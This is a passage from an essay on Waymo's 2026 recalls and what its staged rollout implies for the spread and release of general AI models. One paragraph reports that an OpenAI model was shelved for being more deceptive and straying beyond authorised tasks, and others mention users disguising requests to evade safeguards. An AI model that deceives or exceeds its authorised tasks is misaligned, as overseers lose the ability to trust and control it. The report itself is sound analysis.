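The spring figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form on which Waymo reported the defect. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking off a lane. Waymo traced this partly to a failure to recognise the construction zone and partly to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so that a car could treat the closed lane as safer.

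*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote on 19 May that his Waymo had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". Nobody was hurt, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 13 spring incidents.

Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognising roadworks, gave roadworks more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

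The date of the return to freeways is less clear. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, while Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. A day later, Barmann still expected the cars on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days". These accounts could all be right if Waymo started with limited driving or in particular cities and restored full service later.

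The new software did not solve the problem. Rivers reports from the next recall that there were eight incidents up to 6 November. Waymo updated the software that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers reports that three more cars drove past the cones on 9 November.

California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. It called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and noted that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and fixes. It cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a car that apparently tried to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which police slow the traffic behind them. Potter dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but 9 November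 looks more likely. KQED, writing on Tuesday 17 November, placed it in the previous week, and the recall documents also record three cars entering closed lanes on the 9th.

The order applied only in California. Days later, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five markets that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

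On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet. One concerned the closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars for that fault on 6 November.

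Waymo had not announced a return to freeways by early December. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has not set a date for a decision.

### The school-bus recall

Freeways were a new kind of road for the service, but school buses were not a new hazard. The trouble with school buses began with a software update in cities where the service was already open.

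American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted the behaviour of other road users differently. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new version could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on while children might still be crossing.

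Waymo had the new software version on most of its cars by mid-September. The first known incident of one of them illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September, so the gradual release in the weeks before had not revealed the problem. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall in December, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

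Officials in Austin had counted more violations. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 documented there. She asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times in question, "as requested", and whether it had a fix.

A year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into Waymo's school-bus fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said every car had the new software. This does not prove that the original fault survived, because cars can pass a school bus for other reasons, as one did after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. But the timing gives NHTSA good reason to ask whether Waymo understood the problem.

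Waymo also recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might drive into floodwater. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Including this recall, Waymo filed five in twelve months.

### Did the stages work?

Waymo's defenders can say that opening in stages worked as intended. The company opened freeways late, in a few markets, and first to riders who had asked for them. When the cars failed there, Waymo could stop using freeways and keep carrying passengers on other roads. That would have been much harder for a company that had sold the same system to private owners for use everywhere. Defenders can also point out that 24 cars drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone.

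The absence of collisions in these 24 incidents is limited evidence of safety. Even if the incidents were independent, 24 without a collision would be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 12 percent per incident. They were not independent, since five of the cars went wrong on one day in Phoenix and seven on another in the Bay Area. Closed lanes have people working in them, and cars pass through them at freeway speed. The lack of collisions may be due partly to software that avoids people well even when the car is in the wrong place, and partly to luck.

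These failures also do not appear in the crash statistics. A car that drives through roadworks or past a school bus without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the record. Waymo can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a fault that could kill several people in one night. Its average crash rate is a poor answer to a regulator worried about a particular hazard.

The critics have the stronger argument on whether the stages work as a test. Roadworks are common on freeways, yet almost two years of driverless preparation before the public got in did not reveal the problem, or did not reveal how often it would occur. Waymo's later fixes did not end the incidents. The operational changes after Phoenix dealt with planned closures, and a month later cars were driving between cones in California. The June software was meant to deal with cones, but cars were entering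 closed lanes again by October. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody outside the company can say whether the June fix made the incidents rarer.

Waymo also reacted more slowly as the year went on. In May, its safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. In the autumn, after eight cars entered closed lanes over about five weeks, Waymo issued an update and continued the rides. It told the press that these were "largely isolated incidents". The DMV saw a pattern in much the same events and acted two days after the last three incidents.

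Limiting where the cars go has worked well for containing failures, but much less well for finding them before the public does. In November, limiting them also depended on someone outside Waymo who had the power to close the road.

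## How far does the precedent carry over to other AI systems?

Some people forecast from Waymo's rollout that other AI will also spread slowly. That depends on whether the things that slowed Waymo also slow a chatbot or a coding agent. Waymo is also used to advise AI companies to release their models the way it opens cities, which depends on whether an AI company can do what Waymo does at each stage.

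### The forecast of slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for the forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect the use of AI to take decades to spread through society, as the use of electricity did. Self-driving cars are one of their main examples. A better driving system can drive in more realistic conditions, and engineers use the better data this produces to improve the system again. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours by playing chess against itself. The driving loop took over two decades because safety concerns limited how much developers could scale up from one round to the next.

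Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the result, in which a system can do a task long before anyone can depend on it to do so properly every time. They expect the same gap wherever errors have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the work well. They add that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so the loop may have to run separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

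Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He calls what followed a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

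If Karpathy is right, the time a technology needs depends on how many nines of reliability its use requires. A tool that may fail once in a hundred uses needs two nines, or 99%. A car that only matched the national road death rate would need almost eight nines per mile. Karpathy thinks serious software, unlike hobby programming, belongs in the same category as driving, because one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers.

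Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in August 2026 that better AI will not shorten the process for cars. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he said that even the best models make things up, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that only driverless miles reveal unfamiliar situations, which simulation and human supervision can hide. The freeway failures support his argument, since Waymo's cars drove into roadworks even though the company simulates tens of billions of miles. But as Axios pointed out, high safety standards also favour the company with the longest head start, and advances in AI could still open a faster route. Thirumalai's reasoning also applies less to office work, where people can usually discard a bad result and try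 again.

### Why other AI might spread faster

Patel reasonably objected to Karpathy that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have to some degree. Moving such a model into a new line of work might therefore be like taking a finished robotaxi to a new city. If so, it could be much faster than the first deployment, since Waymo's driverless stages took at most a tenth as long in San Diego as in Phoenix. Karpathy wasn't convinced that the models generalise so well, and said they still had many gaps.

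He conceded more on cost, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". To expand, Waymo needs more cars and, in California, new permits. An AI company needs computing power, but it can start another copy of a model for far less than the price of a car. Many of a model's errors are also easy to undo. For example, a user can delete a bad paragraph. More than a billion people now use AI, four years after the release of ChatGPT.

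Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a tool without changing how they work. They cite a study that found 40 percent of American adults using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, objects that a survey of adults leaves out the models that companies build into their own systems. It also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions more than about AI. The first objection is fair, and the survey is also too old to show how much people use today's agents. The second does less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because how quickly AI spreads depends partly on institutions.

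AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, addresses the driving example. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group attributes the long wait for self-driving cars to current AI's inefficient learning from data, which it expects to improve. This answers only part of the argument, because a faster learner would still have to be shown to be safe to the public's satisfaction, and measuring a low death rate takes a great many miles however the software learned. A teenager can get a licence after a short test partly because one teenager's bad habits affect only one car, whereas a fault in Waymo's software can affect the whole fleet.

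The AI Futures Project is more persuasive about who sets the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases once it was in service. The AI Futures Project responds with a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to buy anything. The same hospital may be slow to adopt official systems that act on patients while its staff consult a chatbot every day.

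### Capability, reliability and adoption

General models are also improving quickly at real work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

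That is strong evidence against the view that capability would improve slowly, but the index does not measure adoption. It doesn't count how many clients hire agents, or what it costs them to find the 59 percent of projects that fall short. The score also doesn't distinguish an agent that always succeeds on the same 41 percent of projects from one that has a 41 percent chance of success on every project. A client could learn which projects to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second delivered.

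In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that difference. They ran each task five times and scored an agent's consistency on it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They also reworded instructions, introduced faults, and compared the agents' confidence with their results.

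In a study of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on simulated customer service and barely visible on general assistant tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. But recent models broke the rules much less often, and their confidence matched their success rates better. The study covers only two benchmarks, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote it, had predicted the gap. Newer models have since overtaken the newest ones it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study is good evidence that the gap persisted into 2026, but it doesn't measure how wide it is for Fable 5.2.

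Rabanser and colleagues also explain that coding assistants could spread anyway because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. The programmer does the same job as the safety drivers Waymo took about eight years to remove. An agent that gets 90 percent of tasks right may be a useful assistant, but few companies could let it issue refunds without human review.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered this comparison after losing bets on self-driving taxis. In 2016 he bet at even odds that they would be available in ten American cities by July 2023, which he thought was 60 percent likely. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), he wrote that in hindsight he would have said 30 to 40 percent. He made about a dozen such bets, but they all concerned the same event, so they count as one wrong forecast, and forecasts made at 60 percent should be wrong four times in ten.

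He concluded from it that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is bigger than it looks from outside, and he expects the same throughout machine learning. But he thinks it's a mistake to infer that reliability will hold back every other use as much. Driving is easy for long stretches, but the driver must not slip up in a rare emergency, while software engineers can test their work and think again. He and Karpathy disagree on this point, and the answer probably depends on the software. Tests catch many bugs before release, but they can all miss a security hole.

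In 2023, Christiano gave a new median forecast of two and a half years for robotaxi service in ten of the fifty largest cities, or about January 2026. Waymo admitted its first public riders in a tenth city in February 2026. On a strict count, his date was some months too early, because Orlando, one of the ten, is outside the top fifty and several cities were still invitation-only. His new forecast was nonetheless much better than his first one or the executives' dates that Brooks collected.

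Waymo's rollout is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon people will let AI act unchecked where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, but a poor guide to how soon they will start using it. It cannot be used to predict misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), because an attacker can do harm with a tool before organisations adopt it.

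### What a company needs to release in stages

Lee and Desai praise Waymo's caution as an example for AI companies, but Waymo was able to open in stages only because several conditions held. General models meet some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Waymo | A general AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded area | A geofence | Lists of approved users, and safeguards that refuse some requests |
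| Unit of exposure | Miles | Requests or tasks, which differ enormously in risk |
| Human benchmark | Crash rates of drivers on similar roads | Good for some kinds of work, poor for harm |
| Local, visible failures | Usually one car on one street | Often hidden, and possible in many places at once |
| Regulator able to withdraw permission | Yes | Sometimes for a hosted model, not for copies people have downloaded |

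A geofence is easy to enforce because the software can compare a destination with a map. A model's safeguards have to identify dangerous requests from their wording, which users can disguise. Miles are also a convenient unit, since Waymo can cut a city's miles and have a fair idea of how much risk it has removed. An AI company that halves the number of requests it handles might remove only harmless ones, such as requests for recipes, and still allow one that helps someone carry out a cyberattack.

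Failures in other AI systems are also harder to see. When San Francisco lost power, people could see the robotaxis stopped at junctions, whereas a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for years. But Waymo's failures are not always local or easy to spot either. Its school-bus fault had reached most of its cars before the first known incident.

Governments have shown that they can withdraw a hosted model. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model over cyber risks, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal procedure. California's action against Waymo in November was different from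 the federal restrictions because the regulator used an existing permit to restrict the company whose cars had entered closed lanes. To act the same way, an AI regulator would need permits and standards in place before an emergency.

### How AI companies staged releases in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models come closest to a Waymo-style release. Anthropic at first deemed Mythos too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that wider access depended on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards, and that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows flaw.

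In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the public got Fable, which had safeguards, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this two-version arrangement for version 5.2 in November, when organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

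The restricted release of Mythos can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable tool. Waymo's invitation stage looks similar but serves a different purpose. Invited riders use the same service everyone will use later, so their trips help show whether it is ready. Mythos users are vetted and work without some of the safeguards, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a hostile member of the public could get around Fable's safeguards.

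OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra was more like one of Waymo's readiness reviews. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. So an AI company can hold back a product that fails its tests, although, as at Waymo, the company chose the standard and judged the result.

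A robotaxi can't hit anyone while it stays in the depot, but an AI model can do damage before its public release if someone steals it or if it misbehaves while the developer's own staff are using it. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be among the most important users of their own models, and sees little to stop them from using the latest ones immediately.

The precedent does not apply once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it. Waymo could take its cars off freeways and update their software, but nobody can recall weights that other people have copied, and those people can remove the safeguards. One company's caution also protects people only while others lack a similar model. Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries, especially states, can match the leading systems within months.

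A staged rollout works better for a particular use of a model than for the model itself. A retailer that wants an agent to handle refunds can start with one product line and a cap on each payment, count the transactions, compare the agent's errors with those of its staff, and switch the agent off if necessary. Rabanser and colleagues recommend something close to this, with minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work. These measures would give the retailer most of the control Waymo has over its rollout, but they wouldn't stop someone else from using the same model to write malware.

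### The cost of waiting

Caution can also do harm. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves model how many people would die on American roads under different release policies. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

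The researchers ran 500 scenarios, and their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, found none in which waiting for large safety gains led to fewer deaths in the long term. The result relies on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the example above, the cars released early are nearly perfect five years before the cautious policy allows any to be sold. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving start-up and said this had not influenced the report.

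For Waymo, the argument supports faster expansion on city streets, where the reduction in injury crashes is already far greater than 10 percent. It doesn't support a quick return to freeways, where the published evidence is too limited to show that the cars are any safer than human drivers.

Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry, and thought the right time to release self-driving cars was somewhere between when they are slightly better than human drivers and when they are nearly perfect. Suppose early release has a probability q of causing a disaster that ends the technology at once, and waiting avoids that risk. By her figures, early release then saves (1 − q) × 1.1 million lives on average, which is more than the 580,000 saved by waiting as long as q is below 47 percent.

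The break-even probability falls if the disaster also kills many people. With N deaths, it is 520,000 / (1.1 million + N), or about one in 15,000 if N is eight billion, roughly everyone alive. Road crashes are different because each kills a few people and engineers can learn from it before the next. RAND's case for learning through use therefore carries over to AI whose mistakes people can survive and correct, which covers most of what people use AI for today. It applies to a system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe only if the chance is extremely small.

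The benefits of advanced AI could also be far larger than those of safer cars. If early release saved ten million lives instead of 520,000, the break-even risk would rise to about one in 800. Waiting is justified only if it reduces the danger. A company that holds back a model while a rival publishes the weights of a similar one gives up the benefits and may prevent very little harm.
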